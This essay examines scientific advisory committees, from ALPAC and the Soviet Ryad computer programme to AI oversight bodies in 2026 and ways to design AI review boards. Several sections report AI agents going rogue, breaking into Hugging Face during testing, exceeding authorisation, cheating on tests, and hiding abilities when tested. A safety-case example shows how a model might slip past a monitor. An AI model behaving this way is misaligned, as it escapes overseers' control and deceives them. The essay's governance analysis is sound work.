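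ALPAC's short report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that the government had more translators than it needed. In one test of machine translation, people who read the raw output took 21% longer than readers of a human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Editors could correct the output, but this was slow and expensive. The committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of becoming useful.

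ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that should not have to promise quick practical results. It also wanted better human translation, and Pierce's covering letter to the Academy's president mentions "an appropriate use of machine aids" for this purpose.

The committee had no power over anybody, but the agencies it advised paid for nearly all the American research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years. It also persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, so researchers interested in it kept quiet for years. A more recent history by Hutchins, *Machine Translation*, puts the interruption at a decade. The funders paid less attention to the encouraging half of the advice. In Language Log's *These can be aptly compared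 with the challenges, problems, and insights*, even a specialist preparing a survey of the field had forgotten that half.

ALPAC was largely right about the systems of its day, which relied on handwritten dictionaries and grammatical rules. Research revived in the 1980s with new approaches. The methods that finally made machine translation good learn from enormous collections of translated text. In 1966 nobody had such collections in digital form, or computers that could process them. More funding for the old systems might have achieved very little.

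But the committee used an odd standard. It compared the machines with good human translators, even though many people who received the Air Force's rough translations were satisfied with them because they came quickly. It also considered mainly what the US government needed. Canada, with two official languages, had different needs, and by the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts every day. Fortunately, ALPAC had less influence abroad, where some groups kept working.

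There was also no obvious way to reverse ALPAC's verdict. A scientist who disliked the DNA guidelines could ask NIH to amend them, but ALPAC had made no rules to amend. It had influenced what funders believed, and the researchers who might have changed funders' minds could not get grants to produce the evidence. Half a century later, work on translation produced the transformer. ALPAC could not have foreseen that, which is a fair defence of its members but also a reason to be wary of verdicts on where a line of research will lead.

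### The Soviet copy of the IBM 360

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had 26 institutes and design bureaus developing computers and related equipment, and more than 30 plants helping to produce them. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* reports that, as a result, equipment from different plants did not work together and software had no common standards. Even the basic unit of data differed, with six bits in the BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet machine, and seven in the Minsk-32. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who wrote the review, was a chief designer of the computers intended to solve these problems.

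The state plan for 1966 called for a single family of compatible computers, known as Ryad ("row") and later as the Unified System. IBM had announced such a family, the System/360, in 1964. Its small and large models used the same instructions, so a program written for one could run on another.

On 27 January 1967 an expert commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on), so that Soviet machines could run software already written for IBM's. Przhijalkovskiy remembers almost unanimous support and no alternative proposals. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, reports one dissenter, Viktor Glushkov, the head of a cybernetics institute in Kiev. Later that year Glushkov and Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, wrote to the ministry in charge. They argued that copying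 IBM would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s, and would waste what Soviet designers had learned. They wanted a family of computers based on that experience.

By the decisive meeting in December 1969, the main alternative to IBM had become the British company ICL, whose System 4 resembled IBM's, according to Rameev's notes, which Malinovsky reproduces. ICL had offered documents, training and joint work on the next generation, while the American embargo prevented IBM from offering anything. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, favoured ICL, and Dorodnitsyn now did too. The project's chief designer and several of his colleagues favoured IBM, partly because East Germany was well ahead with its own copy. Valery Kalmykov, the minister for the radio industry, chose IBM. Rameev left the project, and so did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had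 started it.

The experts may have spent years debating a decision their superiors had largely made before any of these meetings. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier.

The order covered an industry that the state owned outright, and five Eastern European countries joined in 1969. A planning official put the combined workforce at 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. The Ural line ended, and the Minsk factory switched to the new series. Some Soviet designs survived at the top of the range, where the new series was weakest. Factories made the BESM-6 until 1987, and Lebedev's institute went on to develop its own Elbrus computers.

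The project also required every machine to meet military standards. Przhijalkovskiy estimates that the armed forces bought no more than 20% of the computers, so civilian customers paid extra for the rest. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, thinks the standards proved worthwhile.

Historians and participants disagree about the result:

- Malinovsky, who worked at Glushkov's institute, calls the consequences tragic and sees the decision as the first step in giving up a leading position.
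- Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified archives and conclude that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists. But they also find that by 1967 the leadership knew that the gap with advanced countries was growing, which sits badly with the idea of a leading position.
- The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, by Levin, replies to Malinovsky that the quarrel over IBM and ICL hardly mattered because the systems were so similar. Levin adds that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable system software.
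- *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), an American survey, describes the family as reverse engineering, backward by Western standards but of considerable importance.

Levin and Przhijalkovskiy were defending their own work, and Malinovsky was defending his colleagues. The CIA had less of a stake in the quarrel. Its *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that copying a proven design had removed many risks and sometimes saved time and labour. Copying also tied the whole bloc to IBM's architecture. The agency put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s, and expected it to be using equivalents of early-1970s Western models in the late 1980s.

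That forecast was close. Rameev later counted 13,613 general-purpose computers in the Soviet Union at the start of 1989. About half were either from before 1971 or copies of IBM models that had appeared by then. The most common model, a quarter of the total, corresponded to an IBM machine from 1965.

It is unclear how much of this was due to copying. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that Soviet software was at about the American level of 1960, so the country was already far behind before the first copy left the factory. The CIA also blamed weak microelectronics, poor supply and poor maintenance, which would have held back a native design too. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, admits failures in reliability, networking and the most powerful machines, but still thinks the choice to copy was right. The evidence is too partisan for a firm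 conclusion, but copying probably helped for the first few years and hurt later, when the bloc could only follow others' designs.

The objectors were not right about everything either. Levin recalls that Lebedev, perhaps the country's most distinguished computer designer, saw no advantage in making small and large machines run the same programs. The rest of the world found this compatibility extremely useful. But Lebedev also wanted more small computers and better access to large ones over networks, and that judgement has held up well.

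### Better rules or easier questions

The two safety committees did better than the other two. They mostly set minimum standards, they could revise their decisions, and after 1957 both had to explain them in public. But they were also answering different questions.

| Case | Power | Whom it affected | Kind of decision | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Advice that NIH made a condition of grants | Scientists with NIH money | Floor rules, some bans, certified bacteria and vectors | NIH loosened the rules within 30 months |
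| Reactor safeguards | Advice, public from 1957 | Companies seeking reactor licences | Floor rule for each design | Case by case |
| ALPAC | Advice to the main funders | American researchers, through their grants | Verdict on a field | No rule to repeal; funding returned after 10 to 20 years |
| Soviet computers | State order | Most of the industry in six countries | Uniform rule | Very hard once software and factories depended on it |

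Four cases cannot separate these explanations, because the committees with the better rules were also the ones judging safety. Differences within each case are a little more informative.

Publication alone does not seem to be enough. ALPAC published its evidence and reasons, and funders still took away a cruder message than the one it had written. The reactor committee's letter of June 1956 was no worse a judgement for being kept secret, but publishing it let Congress and the unions use it against an agency that wanted to build the reactor anyway. That matters most when the body receiving the advice has an interest in ignoring it.

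In the DNA case, the committee used the same evidence to specify tools and to set a standard for laboratories, but specifying tools did more harm. The San Francisco group got into trouble for using a vector that the committee considered acceptable but that was not yet on the official list, not for working in an unsafe laboratory.

NIH's later loosening of its rules is harder to credit to good design, because it was possible only because scientists could test the main fear in a sealed laboratory and get an answer within a couple of years. ALPAC could not have run a similar experiment to learn whether machine translation would work in 2016, nor could Kalmykov have run one to learn how a Soviet family of computers would have sold in 1985. A promise to revise is much less useful when the evidence takes decades to arrive, or when the decision itself stops people from collecting it.

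ALPAC provides the best comparison because the same people answered an easy question and a hard one. They did well at judging whether the existing systems were good value, which they could measure. They had little evidence beyond their own expectations for judging the field's prospects, and others treated their forecast as a finding despite its cautious wording. The Soviet experts likewise had a sound case that their computers should be able to exchange data and programs, but they disagreed on the much harder question of which architecture would serve for the next twenty years.

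So the safety committees probably owe a good part of their success to having easier questions, though the insulin case suggests that the form of the rule also mattered. Luck may explain some of the rest. The DNA committee was cautious about something that turned out to be fairly harmless, and the Fermi accident injured nobody, so neither committee had to show that it could stop a catastrophe.

An AI safety board would face both kinds of question. It would test whether a finished model helps people make a virus, which resembles NIH's work with mice. It would also choose a method to keep far more capable systems safe, which requires a forecast about a line of research, like ALPAC's.

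## The expert bodies that AI has in 2026

No board of independent scientists can stop a frontier AI project today. Two large panels of scientists, one for the United Nations and one for the European Union, give advice. Only a model's developer and a few governments can hold it back.

The main bodies, in rough order of power, are:

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Strongest power | Public record so far |
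|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publishing assessments | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | European Commission, with national quotas | Formal alert to the AI Office | No known alerts |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Professors from many fields | The university | Holding up grants from one programme | 41 proposals in its first year |
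| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four board members | OpenAI | Delaying OpenAI's releases | No known delays |
| US review under the 2026 executive order | Officials, led by the National Security Agency | US government | Up to 30 days' access before release, if the developer agrees | Two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 |

### The UN panel

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to three-year terms. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

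The UN General Assembly appointed its 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). But the panel has no authority over anyone, and it only reviews existing research on civilian AI, without making recommendations.

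When the panel launched its first report on 1 July, a reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Another reporter objected that describing the science had not worked for the UN's climate panel. Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to discuss policy. He added that people distort the facts when they mix them with their preferences.

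The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* within about three months of its first meeting. In it, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence about whether they work.

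An annual report is slow for this subject. The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, the next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. At the study's rate, AI would by then complete tasks about three to six times as long. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between annual reports.

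A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had played down its disagreements. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement among scientists as well as consensus, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how many members have to agree before it calls something a consensus, and what it does with minority views.

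The panel does not seem to have replied in public. But at the launch Ressa had described the same process as a strength. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim. She also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result was "the minimum we all agree on".

Such a process leaves out more findings when more members must accept each one. Suppose each of the 40 members would accept a sound but alarming finding 90% of the time, independently of the others. The finding would get into the report only 1.5% of the time if all 40 had to accept it, but more than 99% of the time if 30 were enough. A government that doesn't know how many members must agree cannot tell how far the report understates their concerns.

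The complaint is fair, because readers can't see where the members disagreed. The report does describe some disputes among outside experts, such as whether AI interfered in recent elections. It also lists subjects on which the evidence is too weak for a confident conclusion, including the effect of AI on jobs.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's independence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, pay for its work, but the report does not give the amounts or the members' financial interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.) In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged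 conflicts of interest, after an investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do less harm in a body that summarises research than in one that could approve or refuse projects, but they weaken trust in the panel, which is its main asset.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. Its political support may be weakening. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November a UN committee approved a resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The resolution supports the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue. However, РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил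 российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia proposed it, so some countries may have been voting on Russia or on the UN's wider role in AI.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's panel has 60 members, who serve for two years and advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The office can act on their advice. The Brussels Times reports that the members will help decide which models pose systemic risks and how to test them.

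The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information and test the model. If necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

An alert does not stop anything by itself, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. The American reactor committee's 1956 warning helped critics only once it was public, so the effect of the EU panel's alerts may depend heavily on whether anyone publishes them.

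The argument so far has mostly been about who should sit on the panel. Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that EU member states insisted on national quotas. Each country gets at least one expert if a suitable candidate applies. Another rule reserves 80% of the seats, or 48, for people from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. That leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, although American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading models.

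Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert ready for this work. He wanted people who had tested frontier models themselves, including some in their 20s and 30s, and did not want "a panel of retirees". His complaint is close to Yudkowsky's about elderly but distinguished scientists, but Zenner wanted a better panel instead of none. He also accepted that many of the best candidates would have ties to industry, as long as enough of the others had none.

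The quotas may have an advantage that Zenner did not discuss, since experts from 27 countries could share fewer blind spots than experts from a few famous laboratories. The advantage is probably small, because most of those chosen will have read the same papers and studied the same few models.

### Stanford's control over grants

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more direct power over researchers than either panel, but only within the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). They created it because, under US rules, the boards that review research on human subjects should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and because much AI research involves no human subjects.

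Researchers who apply for money from a large AI institute at Stanford submit a short statement of the main risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. After the institute decides which proposals it would like to fund, a panel of professors from fields as different as computer science, history and medicine reads the statements and discusses any problems with the researchers. The institute releases the money only after this review ends.

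Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps colleges keep students enrolled. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep instead of those most likely to drop out. The researchers could respond by adding a specialist in inclusive education to the team and testing whether the system works equally well for different groups.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, and it also raised the risk that other people would misuse the work. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

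These results are encouraging but weak. "Influenced" can mean anything from a new research plan to an extra paragraph, and the study had no comparison group of projects without a review. Researchers who depend on the institute for funding also have a reason to speak well of its procedures, although Bernstein and colleagues had outsiders conduct the interviews.

The design avoids some of the faults of a uniform rule, because researchers propose their own safeguards and the panel asks for changes only where it sees a problem. The panel can recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but the institute makes the final decision. A company with its own money can ignore the process, as Genentech could ignore the rules on recombinant DNA.

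### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the closest thing to a scientist's veto over a leading project. It can delay the release of a model until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Another of the four members, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who led US Cyber Command. The committee is separate from the internal safety advisory group that OpenAI's executives can override.

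OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board in 2024, as Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, and Sam Altman gave up his seat on it. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but all its members sit on an OpenAI board, so they share responsibility for the organisation whose models they judge.

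In autumn 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position by making Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI reorganise to raise money and make a profit more easily. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, OpenAI promised to put safety ahead of financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. He has no seat on the company's own board but may attend all its meetings.

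There is no public record of the committee using its power. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He also described the power as the ability to "request delays", which sounds milder than a veto.

OpenAI has slowed down several times this year, but public accounts do not attribute this to the committee. In August the company paused work on its new Astra models until they met stricter security requirements. It cited its Preparedness Framework, its published plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. In late September it halted training again after more reports of agents misbehaving, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

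A few days later OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain explained that a model that is less lazy about difficult tasks may also be more willing to exceed its instructions. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the wait may have been worthwhile.

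The committee may have played a part in private, or the staff may have seen the problem first, leaving the committee no need to use its power. Outsiders cannot tell which, so it is hard to learn anything from OpenAI about how well such a committee works.

Power over releases also comes too late for some dangers. The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so delaying a release would not have prevented the break-in. Like any company's board, the committee has no authority over competitors.

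### The board California nearly created

In 2024 California almost created a board with legal power over the rules for frontier AI. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. De Mooy (2026) compares this threshold with the EU's 10^25 in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*.

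The bill would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with the governor choosing five members and the legislature's leaders choosing four. It reserved seats for experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and for the AI industry and the open-source community. A state agency would have written regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check those models, and the board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The board would not have reviewed individual projects.

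Some of the strongest objections were to an earlier version of the bill, which would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's author to remove the division. The company argued that AI safety was a young science that needed experiments more than prescriptive rules, and that a state agency might be wrong about how to prevent a catastrophe. This is very close to Yudkowsky's 2001 objection, and it came from one of the leading projects. The legislature removed the division but kept the board and enlarged it from five members to nine. Other critics objected to letting appointees change which models the law covered, because developers could not be sure what rules they would face.

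Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of the threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. De Mooy similarly points out a weakness of computing thresholds, which is that later training can change what a model can do without using much more computing power. But this is arguably a reason to have a board like California's, which could have approved a new definition as the technology changed.

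### Review by the US government

The US government now reviews some models before release, but intelligence officials lead the work. Before this year's order, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

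In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. De Mooy points out that an executive order could not create one unless a law authorized it.

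The White House has said it will keep the system secret. Reports suggest the administration also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments. Developers therefore do not know in advance which models the NSA's director will choose to cover, and outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers are competent.

The release of GPT-5.6 exposed some of the gaps. OpenAI restricted the model to approved organisations for two weeks. By August about 100 organisations had this kind of access, and the government had not published how it chose them. It was also unclear when the 30 days began, what would justify an extension and what would happen at the end. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when time runs out, unless the government can name a legal power to stop it. Slow reviews would then lead to more wrong approvals, but keeping the model restricted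 after the deadline would lead to more wrong refusals.

In June the government also used a much stronger power, when the Department of Commerce issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The shutdown lasted 18 days according to Tucker and colleagues, or 19 according to De Mooy. Officials imposed and lifted it at their own discretion. This is the clearest example so far of an outsider stopping a frontier model, and no scientific board had any say in it. It also shows a drawback of sudden refusals, because customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a system they depended on.

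De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable to review models for security risks before release, and the NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks. It is less clear that the agency can judge whether a model will remain under human control. In May, Hatheway objected that a review by intelligence officials, designed with AI companies, would not be independent. But it would be hard to find enough independent reviewers. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that outside researchers often depend on companies for computing power.

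Governments can also restrict what other experts see. Until 11 October the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to the broadcaster CNA. An advisory body without a legal right to examine models can suddenly lose access to them.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. In July, as co-chair of the UN panel, Bengio had declined to recommend a body to examine models. Signing the letter was consistent with this, because he had said at the time that many scientists, including himself, took part in policy debates outside the panel.

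The proposed body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. The letter urged developers to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments. New models would at first run on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight.

The signatories did not think voluntary promises were enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an agreement with the White House on safety measures, but it has no formal means of enforcement. However, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

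A containment standard would be a floor rule if it let developers choose how to keep a model from reaching other computers. Requiring them to disconnect it from outside networks is closer to a uniform rule, but a less risky one to prescribe, because disconnection works even if the engineers don't understand the model. The requirement would hinder research that needs an internet connection, and it would not address a model that behaves well in isolation but misbehaves after release.

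Yann LeCun did not sign. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He does not seem to have given a public reason for not signing, but he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

The letter partly supports LeCun's view. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, it called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better isolation could have prevented. If LeCun is right, containment standards should be fairly easy to write and check, because engineers already know how to isolate a computer. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the larger fears about AI than to oppose the standards, although existing security agencies might be able to enforce the standards without a new international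 body.

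## Ways to design a board that sets a minimum without prescribing a method

Most of what a board would have to judge is less well understood than containment, which makes it harder to write a rule that sets a minimum without prescribing a method. Proposals from 2023 to 2026 contain several mechanisms that could help, though each has a drawback and some of them conflict.

### Let the developer make the argument

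A board is less likely to prescribe a method if the developer has to explain why its system is safe, in what is called a safety case, and the board decides only whether the explanation holds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes requiring a safety case before a model's main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

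A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and explains why the risk is below a limit if they all hold. Suppose a board will accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that a model copies itself to an outside computer. The developer argues that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model will try in a given year, that the monitoring program misses one attempt in 50, and that the network's defences fail one time in 20. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit.

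The reviewers then look for a step that fails. They might notice that the monitoring program and the network's defences run on the same server, so a model that gets past one also gets past the other. That makes the risk 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, so the case fails. The reviewers do not need to know how to build a better monitor, and the developer can repair the case in any way that works.

Reviewers may still favour familiar arguments. Those in the medical school experiment marked proposals down for novelty, and the American reactor experts of 1956 were more comfortable with the water-cooled designs they knew. If a board keeps accepting one kind of safety case and questioning the others, developers will soon all submit that kind, and the minimum will work as a uniform rule. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a familiar argument has withstood more attempts to refute it. But the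 board could at least be required to name the step that fails when it refuses a case, so that it can't refuse one only for being unfamiliar.

The developer also chooses the evidence, and the model may distort it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may hide its abilities or goals if it recognises a test. Reviewers who only read documents would probably miss this, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers found few of the planted errors. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. A separate audit team would try to break the project's safety methods. These measures make the review slower and more expensive.

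### Several reviewers instead of one

A single board may have a blind spot or too few staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market of private auditors, commercial and non-profit, with access to companies' confidential information. The auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming results on the company's preferred ones, and would also cover models the company uses only internally.

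Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first and lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

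An Illinois law from July 2026, SB 315, makes a version of this compulsory. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

If developers can choose their auditors, they may choose the most lenient. Suppose each of five auditors would pass 20% of unsafe systems, independently of the others. A developer that can find out in advance which auditors would pass its system can get an unsafe one approved 67% of the time. If the government chose the auditor at random, an unsafe system would pass 20% of the time.

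*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines the two methods. If a healthy market of private auditors develops, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. In the example, an unsafe system would get past both auditors 8% of the time and a safe one about 88% of the time. The second auditor therefore blocks more than half of the unsafe systems that a single random auditor would pass, but very few of the safe ones. The gain would be much smaller if all five auditors ran the same tests.

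The other worry is that developers would pay the auditors who judge them. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The auditor of auditors would bring back a central body, which would do little harm if it only checked that auditors were honest and competent. If it also told them how to test, they would all miss the same faults.

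Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that a private market for audits is worth building. The paper criticises a framework for federal law that OpenAI published under the same title in June 2026, which would also rely on outside auditors. Few organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI, and the United States has only about five frontier developers. Khan argues that government assessors could start sooner and might be more independent. ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first and keep a share of them permanently.

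An audit also needs a standard. ARI distinguishes whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which private auditors could check, from whether that framework meets the federal minimum, which only the government could determine. The audits in OpenAI's framework would mainly check the first, according to Khan, so a company could pass by keeping weak promises. More auditors would not fix that, because somebody would still have to set the minimum.

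### Rules that expire and decisions that people can challenge

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken rule can last. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. AI can change a great deal in that time (the transformer was brand new nine years before ARI published its blueprint), so the regulator would update the minimum standards more often. Brundage and colleagues would have individual findings expire. Each audit would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true, which could happen within days if the developer changed the model.

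The drawback is that good rules expire along with bad ones. A company that wants a rule to end only has to persuade Congress to do nothing, which is usually easier than persuading it to act.

ARI would also forbid the regulator to accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. The regulator could still relax a technical requirement if research showed that a lighter one gave the same protection. That exception would have allowed much of NIH's loosening of the recombinant DNA rules. But if the first margin was needlessly wide, the regulator could not narrow it, and developers would have to wait for Congress to do so.

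Published dissents help outsiders see how uncertain a decision was. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to explain how it treats minority views, and a review board could go further and publish them. A developer would then learn which arguments nearly succeeded, and later board members would have a case for changing the rule. Some dissents would have to stay secret, such as any that described a way to get past a safeguard against bioweapons.

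Staff inside a project may also disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which an employee takes a technical objection to a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee could stay anonymous by having someone else present the objection, and could appeal the result. The procedure has to end in a decision, whereas many agencies only record dissent.

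Rotation keeps reviewers from getting too close to the companies they review. ARI would rotate both private auditors and government examiners, and restrict them from taking jobs with developers they had examined. But rotation also loses experience, which is already scarce. A new team may need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and the company could release another model in that time.

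ARI relies on the courts for appeals. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This protects strongly against wrong refusals. The procedure would work well after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but badly against a danger that experts suspect but cannot yet demonstrate.

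### Who sits on the board and how it votes

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers boards that companies set up for themselves, but a public board would face most of the same choices.

The advice on appointments is meant to protect the board from the company. A special committee should usually choose the first members, and the board should then choose its own. Poor first appointments can end a board early, as when Google's external advisory council closed a week after it was announced, largely because of protests against some of its members. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. A decision that someone disliked should never be grounds for removal. A board that chooses its own successors may pick people who think alike, so a public board might do better to have several bodies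 appoint its members.

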